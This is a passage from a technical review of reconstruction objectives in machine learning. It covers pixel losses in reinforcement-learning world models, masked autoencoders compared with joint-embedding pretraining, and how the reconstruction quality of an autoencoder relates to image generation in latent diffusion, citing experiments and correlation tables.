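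They then trained the models afresh on a fixed recording of 100,000 steps, with and without an extra loss on the ball. If $m_p$ is 1 for pixel values that belong to the ball and 0 elsewhere, the extra loss is

$$\frac{\sum_p m_p\,(x_p-\hat{x}_p)^2}{\max\big(1,\sum_p m_p\big)}$$

This is the average squared error within the ball, however small the ball is. If the ordinary loss is an average over the 84-by-84 frame, adding the extra loss with a weight of 0.1 makes each of the ball's four pixels count about 177 times as much as before. In this second test, all policies learned directly from the images that the models generated. The average scores in the real game were:

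| World model | Original agent | New policy in its frozen model | Retrained model, ordinary loss | Retrained model, extra ball loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | −9.6 | −1.0 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | −20.3 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |

The extra loss helped in four of the five models. Simulus provides the most direct evidence about embeddings, because the extra loss trained only the autoencoder that encodes single frames, not the network that predicts the next ones. STORM's main fault was that it responded poorly to the player's actions, which drawing the ball better doesn't address. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, since Lu and colleagues tried three weights for the extra loss in each model and kept the one with the highest score. Results also varied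 widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points for TWISTER.

The first two columns show that a model's pictures can be a poor guide to how well its agent plays. Four of the original agents won easily, although their models' long predictions stopped following the game. A frame predicted hundreds of steps ahead comes from a predicted embedding, so it can lack a ball that the encoder records accurately from the current frame. Dreamer-style agents typically learn from imagined sequences of about 15 steps that start from real experience, so errors have less time to build up. Lu and colleagues also suspected that constant retraining on new experience hides a model's faults. When they froze the models partway through training, two of the five agents clearly got worse, which only partly supports this explanation.

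### Agents without a decoder

If pixel loss can give too little weight to the ball, an agent might do better without a decoder. Most experiments on this question modify DreamerV3. Its embedding combines the current frame with a memory of earlier ones. Its training loss adds together a reconstruction term, a reward-prediction term and divergence terms that keep the embedding predictable. The policy uses only the embedding, so the decoder serves only to train the encoder and the memory.

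Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, replaced the reconstruction term with a prediction of the next frame's features. They tested the agent on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft whose score gives extra weight to rare achievements:

| Agent | What replaces or supplies the image loss | Crafter score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Reconstruction | 14.5% | 11.7 |
| Dreamer-CDP | Predicting the next frame's features | 16.2% | 9.8 |
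| MuDreamer | Predicting actions and future rewards | 7.3% | 5.6 |
| DreamerPro | Matching altered views of a frame | 4.7% | – |
| Dreamer-CDP without feature prediction | Nothing | 3.2% | – |

The difference between the top two scores is within chance variation ($p = 0.10$), and DreamerV3 collected more reward. The bottom row is the best evidence for reconstruction. Rewards in Crafter are rare, so the encoder learns very little without some loss on the images, and reconstruction gives it a detailed training signal from every frame. A decoder is also not easy to replace, since two earlier substitutes did much worse than reconstruction.

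The main argument on the other side is the ball again: large backgrounds dominate the pixel loss. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, replaced reconstruction with a loss on the correlations $C_{ij}$ between coordinate $i$ of a linear projection of the agent's embedding and coordinate $j$ of the current frame's features:

$$\sum_i (1-C_{ii})^2 + \alpha\sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

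The first sum makes matching coordinates agree. The second, with a small weight $\alpha$, discourages different coordinates from repeating the same information. Correlations do not depend on scale, so a coordinate that records a tiny target can count as much as one that records the background. This loss does not guarantee that the encoder will have such a coordinate, but training the agent to predict reward encourages the encoder to learn one.

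R2-Dreamer performed about as well as DreamerV3 on 20 standard tasks that involve controlling simulated bodies and on 50 robot-arm tasks. It also trained faster, taking 4.4 hours for a million steps instead of 7.0. Morihira and colleagues then shrank the important objects in five of the control tasks, for example a ball to a twelfth of its size and a target to a third. On these tasks R2-Dreamer clearly beat DreamerV3. It also beat DreamerPro, which has no decoder either, so removing the decoder is not enough to protect small objects. DreamerPro randomly shifts the images during training, and adding such shifts to R2-Dreamer made it worse. Morihira and colleagues designed these tasks to expose trouble with small objects, so the results don't show how often it matters elsewhere.

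Moving backgrounds also cause problems for pixel losses. In *Contrastive World Models*, Li (2026) trained an agent to make its embeddings informative about local features of future frames. The agent matched Dreamer under ordinary conditions and did substantially better when the scene contained distracting objects or a natural video in the background.

An agent may also need to remember things it can no longer see. In *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026), Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues trained an agent to predict the next frame's features from its history. On four tasks that require finding and remembering objects in a maze of rooms, it far outperformed DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer models of the same size. Like this agent, R2-Dreamer has no decoder, so reconstruction alone cannot explain the difference. When Bredis and colleagues changed the target to the current frame's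 features, nearly all of the gain disappeared. The first comparison in Potapov and colleagues' toy system was unequal in a similar way.

Bredis and colleagues used reconstruction to test their agent's embeddings, although the agent doesn't train with it. They froze the embeddings of their agent, DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer, then fitted a decoder to each. The important objects stayed in their agent's reconstructions over time, but appeared and then faded in the other two agents' reconstructions. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same kind of test on a boxing game, where two feature vectors, one for each boxer, were enough to rebuild the frame. An object drawn in the right place in new frames is good evidence that the embedding records it. An object that fades is weaker evidence that the embedding has lost it,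 because leaving out a small object barely increases the decoder's pixel loss.

These results don't show that agents should never reconstruct. Bredis and colleagues chose tasks in which memory is the main difficulty, and they leave open whether methods like theirs can match reconstruction when fine visual detail matters.

### Reconstructing only part of the frame

Some recent agents keep the decoder but change what it reconstructs. According to *StarWM* (2026), reconstruction ties the embedding to the pixels but overemphasises irrelevant detail, while methods without reconstruction ignore noise but can lose important information. The *StarWM* agent learns which regions respond to its actions or are predictable, and reconstructs only those. It clearly outperformed agents with ordinary reconstruction when the scene contained visual distractions.

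*TaskSense* (2026) follows a similar approach and also gives the decoder information about which regions the agent selected. Without this, the decoder might not distinguish regions removed by the selection from information missing from the embedding, and training would then push the embedding to restore those regions.

Such a method has to find the important region first. Lu and colleagues' extra loss avoids this because a person specifies the ball in advance. StarWM selects regions on an 8-by-8 grid of cells, which can be too coarse for tiny objects. In an 84-by-84 frame, each cell would cover about 110 pixels, so the four-pixel ball would fill less than 4% of its cell, though that is still about 64 times its share of the whole frame. StarWM's selection can also fail when a moving video fills the background, or when an important object moves without the agent directly controlling it, such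 as the ball in a task where the agent must catch it in a cup.

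## When does training to reconstruct produce useful features?

Reconstruction can be a good training task even if reconstruction quality is a poor measure of the embedding. The clearest example is the masked autoencoder (MAE), which fills in the hidden parts of a picture from the visible parts. Its reconstructions are often blurry and sometimes show the wrong thing. But *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen et al., 2021) reports that an encoder trained this way and then adapted to classification reached 87.8% accuracy on ImageNet, the best result at the time among methods that used only ImageNet's standard training set.

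### Filling in hidden patches

Their MAE cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. Remove 147 of the patches (75%), chosen at random.
2. Feed the other 49, with their positions, to the encoder, a vision transformer that outputs an embedding for each patch.
3. Put these embeddings back in their places, and fill every gap with the same learned vector, called a mask token, plus the gap's position.
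4. Feed all 196 vectors to a small decoder, which predicts the pixels.
5. Compute the mean squared error on the hidden patches only, and adjust both networks to reduce it.

After training, researchers discard the decoder and give the encoder whole pictures.

Without masking, this network could copy the pixels and would have almost nothing to learn. For a whole picture, the large encoder used in most of the paper's experiments outputs 196 vectors of 1,024 numbers, or 200,704 numbers in total, which is more than the picture's 150,528 pixel values. With masking, the encoder never receives the hidden patches, so the MAE has to infer them from the rest of the picture. The prediction that minimizes squared error is again an average, this time of everything that could plausibly fill the gap, so some blur remains however good the encoder becomes.

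An MAE can still take a shortcut by continuing the colours and lines of neighbouring patches, which is why He and colleagues hide most of the image. As they raised the hidden share to 75%, the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet rose from 54.6% to 73.5%. The pattern of hidden patches also matters. When the visible patches form a regular grid, every hidden patch has a visible one next to it, and the probe's accuracy was 66.0%. Hiding the same share in large blocks makes guessing much harder, and accuracy fell further, to 63.9%.

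### What masking rewards

Balestriero and LeCun had calculated that masking can favour features that extend over several patches. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, prove a stronger result for a linear autoencoder whose code is a single number. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the data and $r$ the direction that the code records. Leaving aside a penalty on the size of the output, the reward for recording $r$ is proportional to

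$$r^\top \Sigma\, r \quad\text{(plain)} \qquad\qquad \rho(1-\rho)\; r^\top(\Sigma - \text{diag}\,\Sigma)\, r \quad\text{(masked)}$$

where $\rho$ is the hidden share and $\text{diag}\,\Sigma$ contains the variance of each measurement. These variances drop out of the masked reward because a hidden measurement cannot help to predict itself. Only its correlations with visible measurements count.

Suppose there are three measurements. The first two have a variance of 1 each and a covariance of 0.8, because both reflect the same underlying feature. The third is unrelated noise with a variance of 3. A plain autoencoder gets a reward of 3 for recording the noise and 1.8 for recording the shared feature, so it records the noise. With half of the measurements hidden, the reward is 0 for the noise and 0.2 for the shared feature, so it records the shared feature instead.

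Medina Moreira and colleagues prove that when the noise level differs enough between measurements, the masked autoencoder finds the shared feature once the number of samples is a large enough multiple of the number of measurements. Principal component analysis misses the feature however large that fixed multiple is. When the noise is equally strong in every measurement, they calculate that masking gives no advantage.

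However, patches can be correlated in uninteresting ways. In *From Linearity to Non-Linearity*, Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) studied a linear MAE on a ring of 32 numbers in which neighbours tend to have similar values. The encoder put most weight on the numbers at the edges of patches, since these best predict the start of the next patch. The equivalent in a photograph would be learning to continue a stripe from one patch into the next. Larger patches and higher masking ratios made their models draw on more distant parts of the image. On small images of street scenes, short codes from linear MAEs predicted the distance to objects better than codes from a plain autoencoder.

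An encoder also learns more if it trains on each picture under many different masks. Medina Moreira and colleagues compared using fresh masks with reusing one mask per picture throughout training. Without the random cropping and flipping that MAE training usually includes, fresh masks gave better classification on CIFAR-10 and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. With cropping and flipping, much of the gap on the ImageNet subset closed, since even a fixed mask hides different content in each new crop.

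### Probing and fine-tuning disagree

Fine-tuning, unlike linear probing, continues training the encoder on labelled examples. The large encoder of He and colleagues scored 73.5% with a linear probe and 84.9% after fine-tuning, compared with 82.5% for the same network trained on the labels from scratch. The gain over training from scratch shows that pretraining produced useful features, but a linear classifier could not make full use of them.

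Part of the difficulty comes from how the encoder and decoder divide the work. The linear probe's accuracy was 65.5% with a decoder of one transformer block and 73.5% with eight, while accuracy after fine-tuning hardly changed (84.8% and 84.9%). He and colleagues explain that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in producing pixels. If the decoder is too shallow, the encoder's own last layers have to do some of this work, and its output becomes less suitable for recognising objects. Fine-tuning can correct this because it updates those layers, whereas a linear probe uses them as they are.

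Methods that compare embeddings instead of pixels have done better on linear probes. *Stare at What You See* (2022) lists published ImageNet results in which MAE reached 68.0% after 1,600 passes through the training data. DINO, a joint-embedding method, reached 78.2% after 400. The paper's method, which hides patches but matches embeddings, reached 79.9% after 200. Some of the other high-scoring methods on the list took their targets from CLIP, which was trained with captions, so their lead over MAE isn't due only to comparing embeddings.

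### How strong is the irrelevant variation?

*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of when each kind of target is preferable. Both kinds of training first alter the images with augmentations, such as noise, masks or crops. A reconstruction method restores the original image from the altered version. A joint-embedding method gives two altered versions of an image similar embeddings, with a constraint that prevents all images from getting the same embedding.

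For linear encoders, Van Assel and colleagues solved both problems exactly. In their model, some components of the data matter for later tasks and the rest are irrelevant. If a component has variance $v$ across images and the augmentations add variance $a$ along it, the solutions amount to scoring each component and keeping the highest scorers:

$$\text{reconstruction: } \frac{v^2}{v+a} \qquad\qquad \text{joint embedding: } \frac{v}{v+a}$$

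The joint-embedding score depends only on the fraction of the variation that the augmentations leave intact. The reconstruction score is that fraction multiplied by $v$, so large components have an advantage whether or not they matter.

Suppose the important component has a variance of 1 and the augmentations add 0.5, so it scores 0.67 under both methods. An irrelevant component with a variance of 0.5 that the augmentations don't change scores 0.5 for reconstruction and 1 for joint embedding. Reconstruction therefore correctly ranks the important component higher, while joint embedding does so only if the augmentations add a variance of at least 0.25 to the irrelevant one. If the irrelevant component has a variance of 4 instead, the augmentations must add a variance of 2 to it for joint embedding and 20 for reconstruction.

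The general condition simplifies when there is one important component of variance $s$ and one irrelevant component of variance $\lambda$. Reconstruction needs less tailored augmentation than joint embedding when $\lambda < s$, and more when $\lambda > s$. In either case, more unlabelled data cannot make up for unsuitable augmentations, although more labelled data can in supervised learning.

Van Assel and colleagues think joint embedding usually suits real photographs better than reconstruction does, because backgrounds vary so much. The MAE's success on handwriting, described earlier, is consistent with the opposite case, where reconstruction works better. The theory assumes that important and irrelevant variation lie along separate components, but they rarely separate so cleanly in practice. Designing augmentations also still requires knowing which variation is irrelevant.

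To test the prediction on deep networks, they measured linear-probe accuracy on the 100-class ImageNet subset with three kinds of image damage. BYOL, like DINO, is a joint-embedding method. The figures are the relative losses of accuracy between the mildest and the most severe damage:

| Method | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 27.9% | 27.3% | 20.0% | 25.1% |
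| DINO | 12.4% | 12.7% | 6.5% | 10.5% |
| BYOL | 12.0% | 16.1% | 9.0% | 12.4% |

On pixelated images, for example, MAE fell from 64.9% to 46.8% and DINO from 68.7% to 60.2%. Comparing MAE with DINO is fairer than comparing it with BYOL, because MAE and DINO both used vision transformers, while BYOL used a convolutional network. Only the Gaussian noise closely resembles the theory's irrelevant variation. Pixelation and blur mostly remove detail, so MAE's declines there may have another cause, such as a greater reliance on fine texture.

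### The case for pixels

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for pixel targets with Pixio, a model developed largely at Meta and presented in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*. They argue that pixels contain information at every level, from texture to object identity, and that a method designed to ignore low-level detail may discard something a later task needs. They attribute MAE's weak frozen features to its design.

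They first probed each part of a published 32-block MAE encoder and found the best features well before the end. The score for labelling every pixel of a scene by object type was 38.4 at block 20 and 35.1 at block 32. When they classified ImageNet photographs by finding the most similar embeddings, accuracy was 62.1% at block 24 and 55.0% at block 32. This supports He and colleagues' explanation that late encoder blocks take on the decoder's work, and it means that researchers who probed only the final layer had underrated MAE.

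Yang and colleagues made four changes:

- **A deeper decoder.** Going from 8 to 32 blocks raised the similarity-based accuracy from 35.3% to 55.8% in one set of experiments. A decoder that was both deep and wide did worse, perhaps because it took over work that the encoder should have learned to do.
- **Larger holes.** Hiding squares of 2 by 2 patches instead of single patches raised the same accuracy by 19 points with the original decoder, since copying from neighbours became less useful. Squares of 8 by 8 left too little to go on. The final model uses 4 by 4.
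- **More class tokens.** These are extra vectors that summarise the whole image. MAE has one and Pixio has eight.
- **More varied data.** Pixio learned from two billion web images, and its training favoured those that an earlier version had found hard to reconstruct.

The data alone would not have been enough. Trained on the same two billion images, the original MAE design reached 37.9% and a version with the three design changes reached 59.5%. Yang and colleagues also made the task more like plain autoencoding by scoring the visible patches along with the hidden ones, and the features became substantially worse on later tasks. In an earlier experiment by He and colleagues, the same change caused a loss of only about half a percentage point.

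The table compares Pixio with DINOv3, one of the strongest joint-embedding models. NYUv2 contains indoor scenes, KITTI contains driving scenes, and Sintel contains frames from an animated film.

| Test | Pixio | DINOv3 | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2 depth error, large prediction network | 0.268 | 0.320 | Lower |
| NYUv2 depth error, linear probe | 0.366 | 0.559 | Lower |
| Labelling pixels by object type, linear probe | 50.2 | 50.3 | Higher |
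| Robot tasks, average | 78.4 | 75.3 | Higher |
| KITTI depth error, no training on KITTI | 0.083 | 0.081 | Lower |
| Sintel depth error, no training on Sintel | 0.535 | 0.393 | Lower |

Pixio had 631 million parameters and DINOv3 had 841 million. The linear result on NYUv2 is the most informative because it shows that even a simple linear model can predict depth from Pixio's frozen embeddings. The original MAE's error on that test was 0.595.

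Pixio also trails DINOv3 on linear probing for ImageNet classification, although the gap narrows considerably when the last encoder block is trained too. Yang and colleagues note that ImageNet pictures made up a tenth of DINOv3's training examples, while they deliberately added none to Pixio's. They similarly attribute the KITTI result to a lack of driving scenes. They chose mainly tasks that require a prediction for every part of the image, arguing that models trained with text now handle classification better. That choice is reasonable, but a method that preserves local detail should also do best on these tasks.

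The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the target either, because the two models learned from different images and the Pixio encoder in the table didn't learn from pixels directly. Yang and colleagues trained a model with 5.4 billion parameters to fill in pixels, then trained the smaller encoder to match the large model's embeddings. The large model did even better on NYUv2, with an error of 0.238, so the pixel task can produce these features.

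### Comparisons from 2026

In *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources*, Englert and Dubbelman (2026) removed many of these differences by training the same image encoder on the same collection of videos for 80,000 updates with each of several objectives. The objectives were filling in pixels, predicting the embeddings of hidden regions, removing noise, and the combination of joint embedding and masked prediction used in DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. After training, they froze the encoders and tested them on tasks from classification to estimating camera movement. DINOv2's objective gave the best overall results.

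This is evidence against using pixels as the target on a small training budget, but weaker evidence about a large one. The original MAE was still improving after about 500,000 updates, and Pixio trained for about 1.3 million. Englert and Dubbelman limit their conclusions to the budget they tested.

They also combined the two approaches by adding a task that fills in hidden parts of videos to DINOv2's objective. This substantially improved image classification and region labelling, but made the encoder worse at tracking objects and estimating camera position. These results are roughly the opposite of what one would expect if pixel targets simply added spatial detail to an encoder that already recognised objects.

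A third possibility is to keep pixels as the target and change how the loss weighs them. In *DIME*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained MAEs on increasingly large sets of face images and tested how well the fine-tuned encoders detected movements of individual facial muscles. Going from 6 million to 20 million images raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missed detections and false alarms, by only 0.5 points. They attribute this small gain to squared error, which gives a slightly raised corner of the mouth very little weight compared with differences in identity, pose and lighting.

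Their own model reconstructs two photographs of the same person, each from its own visible patches. Besides the usual pixel loss and a loss on the direction of edges, it has a term that compares the reconstructed difference $\hat\delta$ between the photographs with the true difference $\delta$, patch by patch:

$$1 - \frac{\hat\delta\cdot\delta}{\|\hat\delta\|\,\|\delta\|}$$

This term cancels out both what the two photographs share and the size of the change between them. Missing a change one tenth as strong adds one hundredth as much to a squared-error loss, but it adds the same amount to this term. The term does skip the patches that change least, because the direction of their change would mostly reflect noise. With this term, the same increase in data raised the score by 5.9 points.

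Like the extra loss on the ball in Pong, this suggests that the problem lies less in predicting pixels than in summing their squared errors. But training the new model also requires information about which photographs show the same person, which an ordinary MAE doesn't need, so the new model learned from more than pixels alone.

### Does a lower loss mean better features?

A model that reconstructs better has not necessarily learned better features. Bisulco and colleagues trained many MAEs on CIFAR-10 and found that adding layers to the decoder kept lowering the reconstruction error, but linear probes did best with a decoder of two to four layers. Hiding fewer patches also lowered the error but had no clear effect on how well the probes did.

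*ColorMAE* (2024) reports a similar mismatch when comparing masking patterns, which it names after colours. The "blue" pattern had the lowest reconstruction loss, but "green", which had a higher loss than ordinary random masking, gave the best results on later tasks. The "red" pattern, which hid large areas, had the highest loss but did not lead to useful features.

These comparisons are weaker counterevidence than they seem. Filling in fewer or smaller masked regions is an easier task, so a model's lower loss on it doesn't show that the model would do better on the harder one. A fair comparison keeps the masking the same.

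Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On Data Scaling in Masked Image Modeling*, come closest to this. They used one masking scheme and a decoder with a single linear layer, and varied the encoder size (from 49 million to about a billion parameters), the amount of data and the length of training. They then fine-tuned the encoders on five tasks, including classification and object detection. Lower loss on images outside the training set was a good predictor of better performance, with correlations between loss and performance ranging from −0.54 to −0.91.

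Among models that had overfitted, those that reconstructed their training images best tended to perform worse. The correlation between training loss and performance was positive on all five tasks, ranging from 0.17 to 0.75. A large model trained on a tenth of ImageNet's training set had memorised a picture of a dog, and correctly filled in the dog's black hair although the visible patches showed only white.

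Part of the correlation with loss on new images may reflect encoder size and training time, since larger encoders with enough data tend to do better at both reconstruction and later tasks. The correlation also did not hold when Xie and colleagues changed the decoder. Replacing the linear layer with eight transformer blocks raised the loss on new images from 0.47 to 0.50, but accuracy after fine-tuning went from 84.4% to 84.5%. They suggest that the larger decoder overfit and kept the encoder from overfitting.

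A lower loss does not necessarily mean better features, even when only the encoder changes. In the artificial data of Conde Mendes and colleagues, changing just the encoder's activation function reversed the ranking. Xie and colleagues also tested only fine-tuned encoders. Since probing and fine-tuning can disagree, a loss that predicts how well an encoder performs after fine-tuning may still be a poor predictor of the quality of its frozen embeddings.

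## Does better reconstruction make an embedding better for generating images?

Many of today's image generators don't produce pixels directly. They produce an embedding and leave the picture to a decoder. This method, called latent diffusion, goes back to work such as *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) and has three steps:

1. Train an autoencoder to compress images into embeddings.
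2. Freeze the autoencoder and train a diffusion model to turn random noise into new embeddings that resemble those of real images.
3. Decode the new embeddings into pictures.

The SD-VAE, for example, reduces a 256 by 256 pixel image from 196,608 numbers to 4,096, which greatly reduces the computation the diffusion model needs. The 2021 paper describes the choice of autoencoder as a balance between reducing complexity and preserving detail.

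Generated images pass through the same decoder as reconstructions, so a decoder that can't render fine hair from the embeddings of real images is unlikely to render it from generated embeddings. If the diffusion model were perfect, its embeddings would have the same distribution as the encoder's, and gFID would equal rFID. So developers have usually chosen the autoencoder with the best reconstructions. But diffusion models are far from perfect, and an autoencoder can reconstruct images well even if its embeddings are hard to model.

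### Thirteen autoencoders compared

In *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) tested the usual choice on 13 published autoencoders. Five were trained only to reconstruct. Most of the others were also trained to match a vision model's features or to handle noise and masking. For nearly every autoencoder, Xu and colleagues trained two diffusion transformers of different sizes, SiT-B and SiT-XL, for 40 passes through ImageNet. The table shows how well several measures predicted gFID for SiT-XL without guidance. A positive correlation means a better score went with better generated images.

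| Measure | Correlation with gFID |
|---|---|
| PSNR | −0.79 |
| SSIM | −0.77 |
| LPIPS | −0.73 |
| rFID | −0.06 |
| Loss of the diffusion model | 0.34 |
| Interpolated FID | 0.89 |

Autoencoders that reproduced pixels more accurately tended to give worse generated images, while rFID was nearly uncorrelated with gFID (−0.06). But with so few models, that measured correlation is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.5.

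The models also differ in architecture, code size and training data, so the correlations alone don't show that accurate reconstruction does any harm. Fang, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models*, give individual scores for the same SiT models, which allow some closer comparisons:

| Autoencoder | Encoder's training | rFID | gFID, no guidance | gFID, guidance |
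|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-VAE | Reconstruction | 0.16 | 34.06 | 7.82 |
| SD3-VAE | Reconstruction | 0.21 | 26.38 | 6.31 |
| QwenImage-VAE | Reconstruction | 1.52 | 23.62 | 6.19 |
| IN-VAE | Reconstruction | 0.26 | 25.65 | 6.56 |
| VA-VAE, smaller code | Reconstruction and matching DINOv2 | 0.30 | 8.57 | 4.20 |
| VA-VAE, larger code | Reconstruction and matching DINOv2 | 0.15 | 15.40 | 5.36 |
| DM-VAE | Reconstruction and a target distribution of codes | 0.72 | 4.65 | 3.39 |
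| RAE | Frozen DINOv2 | 0.63 | 4.25 | 3.50 |

The first three models have codes of the same shape and were trained only for reconstruction, yet the lower their rFID, the higher their gFID. Enlarging the code of VA-VAE likewise halved its rFID but nearly doubled its gFID. IN-VAE and the smaller VA-VAE have codes of equal shape and almost equal rFID, but the gFID of one is three times that of the other. So the conflict appears even between similar models, and reconstruction quality leaves much of the difference in gFID unexplained.

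The short training probably exaggerates the differences. *AlignTok* (2025) lists an unguided gFID of 5.14 for a VA-VAE generator after 64 passes through the data and 2.17 after 800, so scores after 40 passes measure how quickly a generator learns as well as how good it can become. Guidance also narrows the gaps. FLUX-VAE's gFID is eight times RAE's without guidance and about twice RAE's with it.

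### Halfway between two embeddings

Interpolated FID (iFID), the best predictor in the first table, needs only an autoencoder and a set of images. Let $z^{(i)}$ be the embedding of an image and $z^{(i^*)}$ the nearest embedding of another image. In its simplest form, the method decodes the point halfway between them,

$$\hat z^{(i)} = \frac{z^{(i)} + z^{(i^*)}}{2}$$

and computes the FID between these pictures and the original images. Without the move towards the neighbour, the result would be the ordinary rFID. In a test that varied the distance, moving a tenth of the way raised the correlation with gFID from −0.06 to 0.37, a fifth of the way raised it to 0.63, and halfway to 0.89.

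The version that reached 0.89 follows an arc instead of a straight line, searches a million training images for neighbours, and picks one of the nearest ten at random. The simple version, which uses 50,000 images and one neighbour, reached 0.78. Xu and colleagues compared these settings on the same autoencoders they used for the reported result, so 0.89 may be somewhat too high.

Halfway points matter because of how diffusion models make new images. For a finite training set, the denoiser with the lowest possible loss would lead the sampler back to the training examples. Real networks don't reach that loss, and much of what they generate seems to combine or lie between training examples. In support of this, Xu and colleagues prove that when little noise is left and two training embeddings are much closer to the current point than all others, the region where samples gather is approximately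 the line through those two. This is an idealised case, since a real sample may combine pieces of many images.

The earlier example of two images encoded along one coordinate, with means of 0 and 1, shows this conflict. If the encoder's standard deviation is 0.1, the decoder can almost always tell which image a code came from, so reconstruction is excellent. But the halfway point, 0.5, is five standard deviations from both means. The decoder has had practically no training there, so a generator that produces that code may get a nonsense image. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the codes overlap and reconstruction is worse, but the halfway point is only one standard deviation from each mean, so training covers it well.

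Overlap alone doesn't guarantee a good picture. The equal mix that squared error favours at 0.5 looks realistic only if the two images are alike, so it also matters which images are neighbours. When Xu and colleagues decoded some examples, an image's nearest neighbour in the SD-VAE or FLUX-VAE often showed something unrelated, and the halfway picture was not a valid image. In VA-VAE and RAE, the neighbours had similar content and the halfway pictures looked realistic.

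Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Visual Tokenizers with Generator-Free Diagnostics of Learnability*, similarly describe how embeddings that decode well may form a thin set that only the encoder can reach, or separate pockets, between which embeddings decode to bad pictures. To compute their measure, mode connectivity, they decode embeddings along the straight line between those of two similar images and compare the least realistic picture with the more realistic endpoint. A score near 1 means the pictures stay realistic along the whole line.

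Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should not train the encoder for reconstruction at all, but the second table doesn't support advice that strong. DM-VAE's encoder is trained for reconstruction, with a further loss that pulls its codes towards a distribution derived from DINO features. Its gFID is slightly worse than RAE's without guidance and slightly better with it. Training for reconstruction seems to harm generation most when nothing else shapes the embeddings.

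### From real embeddings to generated ones

Fang and colleagues attribute the problem to a difference in the decoder's inputs. During reconstruction the decoder receives embeddings from the encoder, but during generation it receives embeddings from the diffusion model, which it was not trained on. This resembles the hole problem of ordinary VAEs, except that the embeddings come from a trained generator rather than a simple prior.

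Their procedure moves gradually from reconstruction to generation. It encodes a real image, adds noise to the embedding, lets the diffusion model remove the noise, and decodes the result. The FID between the resulting pictures and the originals is called GAR-FID, short for generation-aware reconstruction. With no noise, GAR-FID is the same as rFID. When noise replaces the embedding completely, the procedure is ordinary generation. As the noise increases between these extremes, the pictures keep some resemblance to the originals but gradually lose their details and layout.

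For the SD-VAE with SiT-XL, the score rises from 0.73 to 22.30 along this path. Because the square root of FID obeys the triangle inequality,

$$\sqrt{\text{gFID}} \leq \sqrt{\text{rFID}} + \sqrt{\text{FID}(\text{reconstructions}, \text{samples})}$$

the FID between the reconstructions and the samples must be at least $(\sqrt{22.30}-\sqrt{0.73})^2$, or about 15. Most of the distance from real photographs therefore arises after the reconstruction stage.

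At a noise level of 0.8, the correlation between GAR-FID and gFID was 0.98 for SiT-XL. This is unsurprising, because at that level most of the procedure is ordinary generation, and it takes 82% of the computing time of gFID. At a noise level of 0.5, it takes about half the time, but the correlation is only 0.61. GAR-FID also requires a trained diffusion model, so unlike iFID, it cannot help to choose an autoencoder before that model is trained. Its advantage is that its score depends on the generator. When Fang and colleagues pooled the results for SiT-B and SiT-XL, the correlation with gFID stayed at 0.99 for GAR-FID but fell to 0.72 for iFID, which gives an autoencoder the same score whichever generator is used.

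Their experiments with a single autoencoder are more informative about embeddings. They kept the SD-VAE fixed and used generators of several sizes from another family, iMF. The rFID could not change, but the unguided gFID fell from 16.4 with the smallest generator to 9.4 with the largest.

Next, they froze the encoder and the generators and retrained only the decoder. They added moderate noise to embeddings, used the generator to remove it, and trained the decoder to reconstruct the original images from the results. This lowered the gFID from 16.4 to 12.4 for the smallest generator and from 9.4 to 7.6 for the largest, but made ordinary reconstructions somewhat worse. The embeddings did not change, so the better generated images came from the decoder alone.

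### VA-VAE and the help of a vision model

Yao and Wang proposed VA-VAE in 2025 after observing, as *Diffusable Latents from Structure-Agnostic Distillation* (2026) recounts, that embeddings with many numbers reconstruct well but are hard for a diffusion model to learn. VA-VAE is an ordinary convolutional VAE with one more loss, which compares its code with the features of a frozen DINOv2. At each position $i$ in the picture, a linear map $W$ brings the code $z_i$ to the length of the DINOv2 feature $f_i$. The first part of the loss is the average over positions of

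$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - m - \cos(Wz_i, f_i)\big)$$

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. With a margin $m$ of 0.5, for example, a position adds no loss once the cosine reaches 0.5, which leaves the code some freedom to record details that DINOv2 omits. The second part compares pairs of positions. If DINOv2 gives two patches of fur similar features, their codes should be similar too.

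The comparison with IN-VAE in the second table suggests how much this helps, although the two models may differ in other ways. VA-VAE's rFID is slightly worse (0.30, compared with 0.26 for IN-VAE), but its gFID is much better (8.57, compared with 25.65). VA-VAE also has good pixel accuracy, and *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) reports a PSNR of 26.26. The survey *Efficient Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that training converged more than 21 times faster than for a standard diffusion transformer, but part of that speedup came from an improved transformer.

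*AlignTok* found similar results by starting instead with a pretrained vision encoder, turning it into an autoencoder and penalising departures from the original features. With the larger of its two code sizes, it reconstructed images worse than VA-VAE. Loosening the penalty and raising the learning rate closed this gap. Generation became only slightly worse and was still better than VA-VAE's.

### A decoder on a frozen encoder

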